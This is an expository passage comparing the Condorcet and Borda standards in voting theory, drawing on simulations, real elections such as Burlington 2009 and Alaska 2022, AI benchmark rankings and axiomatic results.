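Under impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely, there is an exact formula for the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. Imagine that each voter gives every option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score. Fix one option, and call its scores from the n voters u₁ to uₙ. A rival's score from voter i is below uᵢ with probability uᵢ. The chance that the fixed option beats this rival is therefore the chance that more than half of n coins land heads when coin i lands heads with probability uᵢ. Call that chance W. Once the option's own scores are fixed, its contests with different rivals are independent, so it beats all m − 1 of them with probability W^(m − 1). Any of the m options could be the winner, which gives, for an odd number of voters,

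C(m, n) = m × the average of W^(m − 1) over all possible scores u₁ to uₙ.

With three voters and three options, the probability of a Condorcet winner is 17/18, so about 5.6% of profiles are cycles. *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) uses the formula to prove two conjectures from the 1970s. For an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner becomes strictly less likely with each extra option if there are at least three voters, and with each extra pair of voters if there are at least three options. With three options, the share of cycles rises towards about 8.8% as the electorate grows.

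Extra options have a much larger effect. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, simulated elections with 25 voters under the impartial culture model. The share of profiles with no Condorcet winner rose from 8.4% with three options to 24.2% with five, 35.7% with seven and 47.5% with ten.

These rates overstate how common cycles are in practice, because impartial culture assumes that each voter is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, so every majority arises by chance. With 1,000 voters, A's total typically falls within about 16 votes of 500, and chance majorities can easily form a cycle. If 55% of a large population preferred A, a random sample of 1,000 voters would almost never show a majority for B. When the population has real majorities like this, adding voters removes the cycles caused by chance and leaves only those present in the population.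 Chance has more effect in small electorates, which may partly explain why about a quarter of the internet polls used to test BallotRank had no Condorcet winner.

Disagreement between the two rules does not always disappear in the same way. If 60% of a population rank X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank Y, Z, X, a larger sample makes it more certain that X will be the Condorcet winner and Y the Borda winner.

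Chamberlin and Cohen's 1978 simulations support this. They compared impartial culture with a spatial model in which voters and candidates took positions on four issues. The table shows the Condorcet efficiencies, in per cent, for four candidates and 1,000 voters, as reported by the website Accurate Democracy. The Hare rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and the Coombs rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the most last places.

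| | Impartial culture | Spatial, candidates close together | Spatial, medium spread | Spatial, candidates far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Hare | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

In two of the three spatial settings, Borda missed the Condorcet winner more often than it did with random voters (impartial culture). The change was small for Borda but large for Hare. Hare had the highest Condorcet efficiency of the four methods under impartial culture, but its efficiency was only 32% when the candidates were close together. A ranking of methods by Condorcet efficiency can therefore reverse when the model changes, even if the numbers of voters and candidates stay the same.

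### Seven musicians and 60,000 voters

A large set of music ratings also shows that Borda can miss the Condorcet winner fairly often even when cycles are rare. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen built 61,566 elections from Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists. Each election had seven artists, taken from the 500 with the most ratings, and at least 60,000 users who had rated all seven. Only 70 of the elections lacked a Condorcet winner. Borda picked the Condorcet winner in 81.5% of the others, compared with 85.3% in Merrill's impartial-culture simulations with seven options. Plurality picked it in 60.6%, compared with 52.0% in Merrill's simulations.

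Multiplying these rates together gives the share of all elections with each outcome:

| Seven options | Merrill, impartial culture | Hansen, music ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| Same winner under both rules | 54.8% | 81.4% |
| Different winners | 9.5% | 18.5% |

Cycles almost vanished in the real ratings, but the share of elections in which the Borda and Condorcet winners differed nearly doubled. One of the paper's reviewers found the low Condorcet efficiency puzzling, because earlier work had described impartial culture as the worst case. The only explanation Hansen could offer was the large number of tied ratings. But Borda can do worse on real data than on random data. For example, if ten thousand elections all had the same ballots as the five-voter example, none would contain a cycle, and Borda would miss the Condorcet winner in all of them.

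The ties call for some caution, since almost 30% of all ratings were zero and about 24% were 90. Hansen broke ties at random when filling in the ballots for Borda and plurality, but left them unbroken when looking for the Condorcet winner. With 60,000 voters, random tie-breaking should mostly cancel out in the Borda scores, though it could still decide close races. The elections also overlap heavily, reusing the same popular artists and many of the same users, so the 18.5% rests on far fewer than 61,566 independent cases. It also describes only the best-known musicians on one website.

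### Races, charts and city rankings

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, used a much wider range of sources. They collected 7,582 elections, mostly from sports results, music charts and published rankings, and analysed twelve datasets in detail. They first removed voters and options until every remaining voter had ranked every remaining option. To make the datasets comparable, they generated 500 smaller elections from each. For each smaller election, they picked one of the dataset's elections at random, then drew 15 of its options and, with replacement, 30 of its votes.

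Few of the "voters" are people stating opinions. The table describes seven of the datasets and gives, for each, the average number of option pairs, out of 105, that two votes in the same election rank in opposite order. Random rankings would average 52.5.

| Dataset | What counts as one vote | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing top 16 | One week's official ranking of fighters | 4.4 |
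| Football week | One outlet's ranking of college teams | 14.4 |
| Formula 1 race | Drivers' times on one lap | 32.8 |
| Formula 1 season | Finishing order in one race | 36.6 |
| Tour de France | Riders' times on one stage | 37.8 |
| Country ranking | One indicator of national happiness | 43.8 |
| City ranking | One indicator of quality of life | 49.2 |

A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of the elections, and Borda picked it in 88% of those. The two rules therefore chose different winners in about 10% of all elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality also picked it 88% of the time, and Hare picked it 94% of the time. The plurality result surprised Boehmer and Schaar because plurality uses so much less of each ranking than Borda does.

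The averages hide large differences between datasets. In the five datasets with the most similar votes, including boxing and football, about 96% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and every rule picked it at least 95% of the time. In the city rankings, only 37% of elections had one. Indicators of city life often conflict, since large cities tend to have both more health care and more pollution.

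Some elections lack a Condorcet winner because the design uses 30 voters, which allows a contest between two options to end 15 to 15. An option that ties one contest and wins the rest does not count as a Condorcet winner. In 8% of all elections, and 28% of the city elections, no option won every contest but at least one lost none. In the remaining elections without a Condorcet winner, about 6% of all elections and 35% of the city elections, every option lost at least one contest, and only these elections must contain a majority cycle.

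Borda's worst results came from Formula 1, where it picked the Condorcet winner only 77% of the time, both for laps within a race and for races within a season. The other rules did much better on the same elections. A plausible explanation is that a fast driver occasionally has a very bad lap or race. A driver who falls from first to last among 15 loses 14 Borda points, but only one vote in each head-to-head contest. The city rankings had far fewer Condorcet winners than the Formula 1 data, but when there was one, Borda picked it at least as often. How much voters disagree overall helps to predict whether a Condorcet winner exists, but Borda's chance of picking it depends more on how unevenly the votes fall across that candidate's head-to-head contests.

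The rules agreed far less often when there was no Condorcet winner. Over all elections, the share in which two rules chose the same winner ranged from 74% for Borda and plurality to 96% for Hare and plurality with a runoff. Among elections without a Condorcet winner, Hare and plurality with a runoff still agreed in 82%, but agreement between every other pair was 27 to 48 percentage points lower than over all elections. The rules formed two groups, one with Borda and Copeland and the other with the three rules that rely on first places. So without a Condorcet winner, Borda tends to agree with Copeland, a Condorcet-consistent rule, rather than with plurality. Boehmer and Schaar conclude that earlier studies found near-unanimity among voting rules largely because the elections they examined almost always had a Condorcet winner, which most rules picked.

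These rates can't be used to predict how often the rules would disagree in political elections, which usually have fewer options and many more voters. The twelve datasets also don't deserve equal weight as evidence, although each supplies 500 elections to the averages. All 500 city elections come from a single table of 12 indicators, while the football-season elections come from more than 2,400 original elections. In several of the sports datasets, each vote is an update of the one before, which is part of why the votes agree so closely.

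### When the voters are AI metrics

Tests of AI models often score each model by several metrics, and one can treat each metric as a voter that ranks the models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, did this with results for 23 language models of the GPT-4 generation on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, three metrics ranked three of the models as follows:

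| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of output in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

Two out of three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

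That count shows that most subjects contain at least one cycle, but it doesn't measure how common cycles are within a subject. There are 1,771 ways to choose three models from 23. If three metrics ranked the models at random, about 5.6% of those trios, or nearly 100, would form a cycle. The six subjects without any cycle are therefore more surprising, and they suggest that the metrics' rankings have a good deal of structure. Even when three mediocre models form a cycle, some other model may still beat them all. In a separate test, Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that 1,426 of them, or 41%, had single-peaked rankings in every subject, which rules out cycles.

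In a second study from the same year, *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no disagreement between the two rules. They asked four newer models to judge how firmly companies had committed themselves in 253 answers to investors' questions. They varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the models' output and the metric, which produced 75 rankings of the four models. They combined these by the Borda count, by ranked pairs (a Condorcet-consistent method) and by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Borda and ranked pairs gave identical results, but Bradley–Terry swapped the third and fourth models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.

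Chang and colleagues traced the swap to two metrics that barely distinguished the models. One gave credit for answers within one step of the correct label on a five-step scale, so always giving the most common label would score 91%. The other measured accuracy on each model's worst category, and the rarest category had only two examples. They removed both metrics under rules fixed in advance. All three methods then agreed when applied to the remaining 45 rankings, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Condorcet winner and no cycles. Removing either metric alone also restored agreement, but removing one of the sound metrics instead did not.

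Chang and colleagues leave open whether poor metrics caused the swap or whether it reflected a near-tie between two models whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point. Their results are also weak evidence of how common cycles are. Claude beat the other three models, and a Condorcet winner cannot belong to a cycle, so only one of the four possible trios could have formed one. The two studies are therefore compatible. Gordienko and colleagues set accuracy against speed and brevity and had hundreds of times as many trios in which to find a cycle, whereas Chang and colleagues used several measures of the same skill on a handful of models with a clear leader. In that setting, Borda and ranked pairs picked the same winner in all nine sets of metrics tested, including two sets that each consisted of a single faulty metric.

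## Why take the Condorcet winner as the standard?

Supporters of the Condorcet winner see no reason to give up majority rule when there are more than two options. In the Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Condorcet Voting*, the law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin start their case from what they call the majority will principle. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, choosing anything else overrules a majority.

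In their example, 45 voters rank three candidates Red, Purple, Blue, 25 rank them Purple, Red, Blue, and 30 rank them Blue, Purple, Red. Red wins under plurality voting with 45 first places. Red also wins a runoff, since Purple drops out with the fewest first places and Red then beats Blue 70 to 30. Yet 55 of the 100 voters prefer Purple to Red, and 70 prefer Purple to Blue. The Borda count also elects Purple, so the example is an argument against plurality and runoffs but not against Borda. An argument against Borda requires a profile like the five-voter example, where Borda picks Y although three of the five voters prefer X.

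A second argument is that a coordinated majority can overthrow any choice other than the Condorcet winner, as Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) note in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. If the five voters settle on Y, the three who prefer X can call another vote and replace it. No proposal to replace X with Y or Z can then win a majority. This stability matters most in a committee or a club, which can reopen a decision at its next meeting. It doesn't imply that many people are enthusiastic about the winner, who may be nobody's first choice.

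### Removing a losing option

A Condorcet winner also remains the Condorcet winner when a losing option drops out, because its contests with the remaining options do not change, but the Borda winner may change. If Z withdraws from the five-voter example, three voters rank X above Y and two rank Y above X, so X wins the Borda count.

| | With Z | Without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for X against Y | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
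| Borda scores | X 6, Y 7, Z 2 | X 3, Y 2 |
| Condorcet winner | X | X |
| Borda winner | Y | X |

When Z withdraws, Y loses the 5 points it had from beating Z, while X loses only 3. This reverses the Borda result, even though no voter has changed their mind about X and Y, and Z was never going to win.

Arrow's independence condition is closely related to this property, but it concerns what happens when voters change their rankings of a third option, rather than when that option is removed. When a Condorcet winner exists, it passes both tests. Condorcet made a similar complaint about the votes for Jack, and it applied to other points systems as well as Borda's. In the example of 81 voters, Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, while Paul has 39 and 31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a points system can therefore put Peter ahead only if it gives more points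 for second place than for first.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, use the idea to define the kind of spoiler that a voting method should guard against. Option B spoils the election for A if A would win without B and more voters prefer A to B than B to A, but neither wins when B runs. Their real-world example is the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore and Ralph Nader took 97,488. Florida did not collect rankings, but Gore would plausibly have beaten either rival one-on-one. By the same definition, Z is a spoiler for X when the five voters use the Borda count.

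Holliday and Pacuit accept that a losing option can sometimes change who wins. Suppose A narrowly beats C, B beats A by a larger margin, and C beats B by the largest. They think C should win because its only loss is the narrowest of the three, although A would win if B withdrew. Their definition allows this because A loses to B. Foley and Maskin grant in a note that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of Arrow's condition, which they call "arguably more justifiable" than the full one.

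### Burlington and Alaska

Instant-runoff voting, also called the Hare rule, transfers an eliminated candidate's votes to the next choice on each ballot. Two American elections are famous because this method eliminated the Condorcet winner.

In 2009 Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. The last three candidates were the Republican Kurt Wright, the Progressive Bob Kiss and the Democrat Andy Montroll. Montroll had the fewest first-place votes among the three and was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) gives the head-to-head counts, which show that Montroll would have beaten either of them. Alaska used the same method in its August 2022 special election for the US House, where the Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Begich was eliminated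 first and Peltola beat Palin, but *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) shows from the ballots that Begich was the Condorcet winner.

| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First places with three candidates left | Wright 3,297, Kiss 2,982, Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799, Palin 58,973, Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,313, Wright 4,061 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
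| Condorcet winner against the elected candidate | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Condorcet winner against the runner-up | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |

Critics of instant runoff point out that the runner-up was a spoiler in both elections, because Montroll would have won in Burlington if Wright had not run, and Begich would have won in Alaska if Palin had not run. Graham-Squire and McCune describe the Alaskan result as a conversation in which the voters choose Begich over Peltola, then switch to Peltola when told that Palin is also available. In Burlington, extra support could also have made Kiss, the winner, lose. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), this would have happened if 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, because Wright would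 then have been eliminated before Montroll. Burlington's voters repealed the system after the controversy.

Defenders of instant-runoff voting reply that the Condorcet winner is the wrong test. Terry Bouricius, an analyst for the pro-instant-runoff group FairVote and a former legislator from Kiss's party, makes this case in *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election* (2009). He objects that a Condorcet winner may be no voter's first choice, and he fears that candidates would then campaign to avoid offending anyone. Foley and Maskin consider the same feature a merit because it favours candidates who can bridge a divide.

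Bouricius gives more weight to two other criteria, later-no-harm and mutual majority. Later-no-harm requires that listing a second choice never hurt a voter's first choice. Instant runoff satisfies this because it counts the second choice only after eliminating the first. Condorcet methods do not, because they use both choices at once. In Burlington, 2,043 of Kiss's supporters ranked Montroll above Wright, and without those preferences Montroll would have lost to Wright and so would not have been the Condorcet winner. Mutual majority requires that if more than half the voters rank a group of candidates above everyone else, the winner come from that group. This gives no reason to pass over a Condorcet winner, who always belongs to such a group because anyone outside it loses to everyone inside.

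*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) offers a more elaborate defence. It distinguishes broad support, which counts every ballot in each head-to-head contest, from core support, which leaves out voters whose favourite is another major candidate. In Alaska, leaving out Palin's supporters puts Peltola ahead of Begich by 75,799 to 53,810. The full count adds 34,049 of Palin's supporters who preferred Begich and only 3,652 who preferred Peltola, so Begich wins. Hyman and colleagues justify leaving these voters out by freedom of association, the principle that lets a party's members choose their candidate without outsiders. They acknowledge that the argument depends on political context that the ballots do not record. The analogy with a party choosing its candidate also seems weaker for a general election, because the winner will represent the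 excluded voters too.

Neither election helps to decide between Borda and Condorcet, because both standards pick the same candidate in each. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found that five versions of the Borda count all elect Montroll, and Foley and Maskin calculate that Begich was the Borda winner in Alaska. Elections in which instant runoff passes over a Condorcet winner are also rare. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no other American example, and they conclude that the Alaskan result does not necessarily discredit instant runoff.

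Foley and Maskin answer that past elections understate the difference, because the voting method affects who runs. Their example is the moderate Republican senator Rob Portman, who retired before Ohio's 2022 election. They guess that Portman would have been the first choice of only 16% of voters but would have beaten the Republican JD Vance by 54% to 46% and the Democrat Tim Ryan by 60% to 40%. Nobody collected voters' rankings of the three, so these figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

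### Cycles and rival Condorcet methods

Methods that choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists can disagree when there is none. Foley and Maskin give an example with 100 voters and three options, relabelled here as D, E and F. In it, 35 voters rank D over E over F, 34 rank E over F over D, and 31 rank F over D over E.

| | Win | Defeat | Margin of defeat | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
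| D | beats E, 66–34 | loses to F, 35–65 | 30 | 101 |
| E | beats F, 69–31 | loses to D, 34–66 | 32 | 103 |
| F | beats D, 65–35 | loses to E, 31–69 | 38 | 96 |

Minimax picks D, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Black's procedure falls back on the Borda count and picks E. Both methods are Condorcet-consistent, so we can't use Condorcet consistency to decide which is right.

Condorcet's answer for three options was to set aside the smallest of the three majorities and follow the other two. Here that means ignoring F's win over D, which leaves the order D, E, F. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that most of the well-known Condorcet methods, including minimax, the Kemeny rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, give the same result as this rule for three options. Black's procedure and the Copeland rule are exceptions.

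The agreement does not hold with more options. In *Stable Voting* (2021), Holliday and Pacuit construct a four-candidate election in which their method, Stable Voting, elects A, as do ranked pairs and Schulze's method. When they add a fifth candidate, E, whom A beats by 20 votes, ranked pairs switches to C and Schulze's method to B, although E wins under neither. Holliday and Pacuit designed Stable Voting to avoid such switches. It goes through the head-to-head contests from the largest margin to the smallest and elects the first candidate who would also win if the opponent in that contest withdrew. A further condition excludes certain contests that the candidate loses. The method therefore extends the argument about losing options to elections without a Condorcet winner, but in rare cases moving the winner up a ballot makes it lose.

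The disagreement can affect real elections. Todd and Volić found that in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson has the smallest defeat and so wins under minimax. Adding up each candidate's margins gives the Borda order when unranked candidates share the remaining points, and by this measure Resnick leads Hutchinson by 258 to 253. Black's procedure would therefore elect Resnick, though counting a few ballots differently could change the result.

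Foley and Maskin do not think the choice among Condorcet methods matters much in politics. Of 185 American ranked-choice elections from 2002 to 2022 in which no candidate won a majority of first-place votes, all but two had a Condorcet winner. However, none of these elections used a Condorcet method, and voters might have ranked the candidates differently under one. The argument is also much weaker outside politics. Most elections in Boehmer and Schaar's city rankings had no Condorcet winner, so the outcome would depend heavily on the fallback rule.

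### Voters who do better by staying home

Voting sincerely should not give a voter a worse result than staying home. This requirement is called participation, and a violation of it is a no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent method that always picks a single winner violates participation for some set of voters' rankings. His proof used 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) reduced the number to 12 with software that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also showed that 12 is the minimum by using the software to construct a Condorcet-consistent method that satisfies participation for four options and up to 11 voters.

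Particular methods fail sooner. Brandt, Geist and Peters prove that the Kemeny rule needs only four voters, however it breaks ties. Suppose the voters rank four options as follows:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

The profile is symmetrical, so all four options tie under the Kemeny rule. Suppose the tie-break picks D, which the first voter ranks last. If that voter stays home, the ranking C, D, A, B agrees with 12 of the remaining 18 pairwise judgments, more than any other ranking, and C wins. The first voter prefers C to D and so does better by not voting. Breaking the tie differently only changes which voter gains by staying home, because each option is last on one ballot.

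The Borda count doesn't have this problem. A voter who ranks X above Y gives X more points than Y, so the extra ballot can never move Y past X. The objection therefore favours Borda, but it doesn't favour instant runoff, which has the same problem. Peltola won Alaska's instant-runoff election, but Graham-Squire and McCune found that if 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

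Holliday and Pacuit reply that participation is too demanding. A voter who ranks X above Y, with both in the middle of the ballot, also supports the options above X, and that support may cause X to lose. They care about two narrower requirements. Positive involvement says that new voters who rank an option first must not make it lose. Negative involvement says that new voters who rank an option last must not make it win. A method that violates either one responds in the wrong direction to clear support or clear rejection, even if nobody stays home for strategic reasons. The Kemeny example violates negative involvement, since the first voter's ballot turns D from a loser into a winner.

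Some Condorcet-consistent methods meet both requirements, including minimax and Split Cycle, the method that Holliday and Pacuit propose. Others, such as the Copeland rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, fail them. Split Cycle finds the narrowest victory in each majority cycle, discards these victories and elects whichever option is left undefeated. Unlike minimax, it is also unaffected by clones, but it can leave several options undefeated and then needs a tie-break. The choice of method matters more when there are more options. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) reports simulations in which failures of positive involvement become significantly more frequent as the number of options grows.

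Moulin showed that, with three options, minimax avoids the no-show paradox if ties are broken in a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters later proved that, with three options, any Condorcet-consistent method that avoids the paradox must always choose from among the minimax winners, provided that duplicating every ballot does not change its result. Every Condorcet-consistent method still fails a related test about merging two electorates.

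Minimax has its own serious flaw. With four or more options, it can elect one that loses every head-to-head contest, if those losses are narrow and the other options beat one another by wide margins. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, still prefers it to about 20 other methods, partly because it did well in simulations based on spatial models. To avoid this flaw, Darlington proposes applying minimax only within the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group.

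### A narrow majority against a large minority

In the five-voter example, X wins although two voters rank it last. Y looks like the better compromise because it is first or second on every ballot. X would also win with 51 voters in the first group and 49 in the second. When preferences are single-peaked, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle of the line. Foley and Maskin say that Condorcet voting favours compromise for this reason, but it favours a centrist only if the median voter does. In the five-voter example, the order on the line is X, Y, Z and the median voter's favourite is X, at one end.

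Supporters can reply that majority rule has the same feature with two options. If X and Y are the only choices, X wins by 3 to 2 under the Borda count as well, however much the two voters dislike it. The rankings also do not show that their dislike is strong, only that they place Z between Y and X. Without Z, they rank X one place below Y, just as the other three rank Y one place below X. Inferring strength of feeling from the gap in the full ranking therefore depends on which other options happened to be available. This reply does not show that strength of feeling is irrelevant. If X would do the minority serious harm, a Condorcet-consistent method still picks X, and measuring that harm requires more than rankings.

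Foley and Maskin grant that the Borda count takes some account of intensity, but they warn that it also rewards voters who exaggerate. They imagine that in Alaska, 12% of voters, all of whom ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin last, had moved Begich to last place. By their rounded percentages, Peltola would have become the Borda winner. By the full ballot counts, however, the winner would have been Palin, the candidate these voters liked least. Begich's score would have fallen from about 211,600 to 189,000 and Palin's would have risen from about 167,200 to 189,800, while Peltola's stayed at 187,000.

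## Why take the Borda count as the standard?

Supporters of the Borda count object that Condorcet's principle ignores the size of each win and so discards most of the information in voters' rankings. The Borda count adds up every vote an option receives in every head-to-head contest, so options with broad support do well. In the five-voter example, Y scores higher than X because Y's average position is 1.6 and X's is 1.8.

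Borda justified the equal steps in points between places by arguing that, in Barnett's translation, "there is no reason to say" that a voter sees a larger gap between first and second place than between second and third. This is a weak justification if voters typically care a great deal about their favourite and little about the rest. Condorcet noticed that the result could depend on the points chosen.

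Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, give a formula that locates the disagreement with majority voting. Let n(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y, and let g(x, y) be the number of times a third option stands between the two on those voters' ballots. Then

Borda score of x − Borda score of y = [n(x, y) − n(y, x)] + [g(x, y) − g(y, x)].

The first bracket is the majority margin, which for X and Y in the five-voter example is 3 − 2 = 1. The second is 0 − 2 = −2, because Z is between Y and X on two ballots. The total, −1, is X's 6 points minus Y's 7. If two options are adjacent on every ballot, the second bracket is zero and both rules put them in the same order. The dispute is therefore about whether the options in between should count.

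### Young's four axioms

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four axioms. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, restate them for full rankings. For winners they come to this:

- Neutrality: if the options swap names, the winners swap names in the same way.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
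- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the options tie.
- Consistency: if two separate electorates each choose A, their union chooses A too. More exactly, if the two sets of winners overlap, the union's winners are the options in the overlap.

Many rules besides the Borda count satisfy the first three conditions, including the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Plurality voting fails cancellation. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every head-to-head contest is tied 1–1, but B loses because neither voter ranks it first.

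Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, cite Young's theorem that a consistent choice rule which treats all voters alike and all options alike must be a scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each place and may use further points systems to break ties. Equal treatment of voters is not one of the four conditions because it follows from cancellation and consistency. Suppose the three places are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃. On the two ballots that ruled out plurality, A and C each get s₁ + s₃, while B gets 2s₂. Cancellation requires these totals to be equal, so second place must be worth exactly halfway between first and third. Faithfulness requires first place to be worth the most, which leaves only the Borda count.

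### Merging two electorates

Consistency requires that if two committees each choose A when meeting separately, they also choose A when meeting together. This seems a modest requirement, but no Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners satisfies it, as an example with nine voters proves. The first electorate has six voters in a balanced cycle: two rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. In the second electorate, two voters rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B.

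| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Second electorate | 3–0 | 2–1 | 0–3 |
| Both together | 7–2 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The rule must choose at least one option in the cycle. Suppose A is among its choices; if not, the same argument works with the options renamed. A is the Condorcet winner of the second electorate, so consistency requires A to win the union. But in the union C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose C instead. The Borda count chooses A in both the second electorate and the union, where A has 11 points, C 10 and B 6.

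Young and Levenglick prove the general result with a similar construction, which can start from any profile that lacks a Condorcet winner. Condorcet's principle creates no conflict among profiles that have one, because if A beats B in both electorates, A also beats B in the union. The conflict arises when the rule must also give a result for a cycle.

The Kemeny rule escapes because it produces rankings, and for rankings consistency asks for something different. It requires only that if two electorates produce the same collective ranking, their union produce it too. Kemeny satisfies this because a ranking's agreements with the voters add up across electorates. Among the first six voters above, three rankings tie: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The other three voters produce A, C, B. No ranking appears in both results, so consistency demands nothing, and the union is free to produce C, A,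 B. Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny is the only neutral and consistent rule for rankings that never places an option directly above one that beats it. (They add a matching condition for ties.)

This answers the charge that Condorcet's principle and consistency can't be combined, but it helps less when a group needs only a winner. A comes first in a Kemeny ranking for each of the two electorates but loses when they merge.

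### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet's 81-voter example against Borda raises the same issue. The second column of this table gives the ballots, with A for Peter, B for Paul and C for Jack. The last two columns are part of a reply by the mathematician Donald Saari, a longtime defender of the Borda count.

| Ranking | Voters | In balanced cycles | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | 20 |
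| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 1 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12 and has the highest Borda score, with 109 to A's 101 and C's 33.

Saari replies that the majority for A is an artefact. Ten voters with the ranking A, B, C, ten with B, C, A and ten with C, A, B form a symmetrical group in which every option has ten first places, ten second and ten last. Such a group gives no reason to prefer any option to another. The same is true of the three voters in the reverse cycle. Removing these 33 voters leaves 20 who rank A, B, C and 28 who rank B, A, C, so B beats A and C comes last. The larger cycle had added 10 votes to A's margin over B and the smaller one had taken away 1, which turned a deficit of 8 into a lead of 1.

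Cyclic preferences don't affect the Borda count because, as Saari (2006) points out in *Which is better*, adding up head-to-head votes cancels them and leaves a tie. Saari (1999) had called the Condorcet winner "seriously flawed" as a standard for the field.

The argument holds even when the ballots contain no complete cycles. In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker uses a method that electrical engineers apply to currents to split the margins into a cyclic part and a part that carries the Borda differences. With three options, the cyclic part is the average of the margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. For the 81 voters, these margins are 1, 57 and −39, which average about 6.3. A's margin of 1 over B is therefore the sum of about 6.3 from the cyclic part and about −5.3 from the difference in Borda scores. In the five-voter example, nobody ranks Z, X,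 Y, so the ballots contain no complete cycle, but the margins still have a cyclic part of 5/3, which is larger than X's one-vote lead over Y.

A supporter of Condorcet can grant that the voters in a balanced cycle, taken alone, leave all three options tied, without accepting that they should have no effect when they join other voters. That second claim applies consistency to a tied electorate, and anyone who insists on the Condorcet winner has already given up consistency. By Kemeny's measure, the cycle also carries some information about the order of the options, though none about which is best. Among the 30 voters in the larger cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with 50 of the 90 pairwise judgments, while the other three rankings each agree with only 40. Both sides do agree that two exactly opposite ballots cancel, because removing them changes no majority margin.

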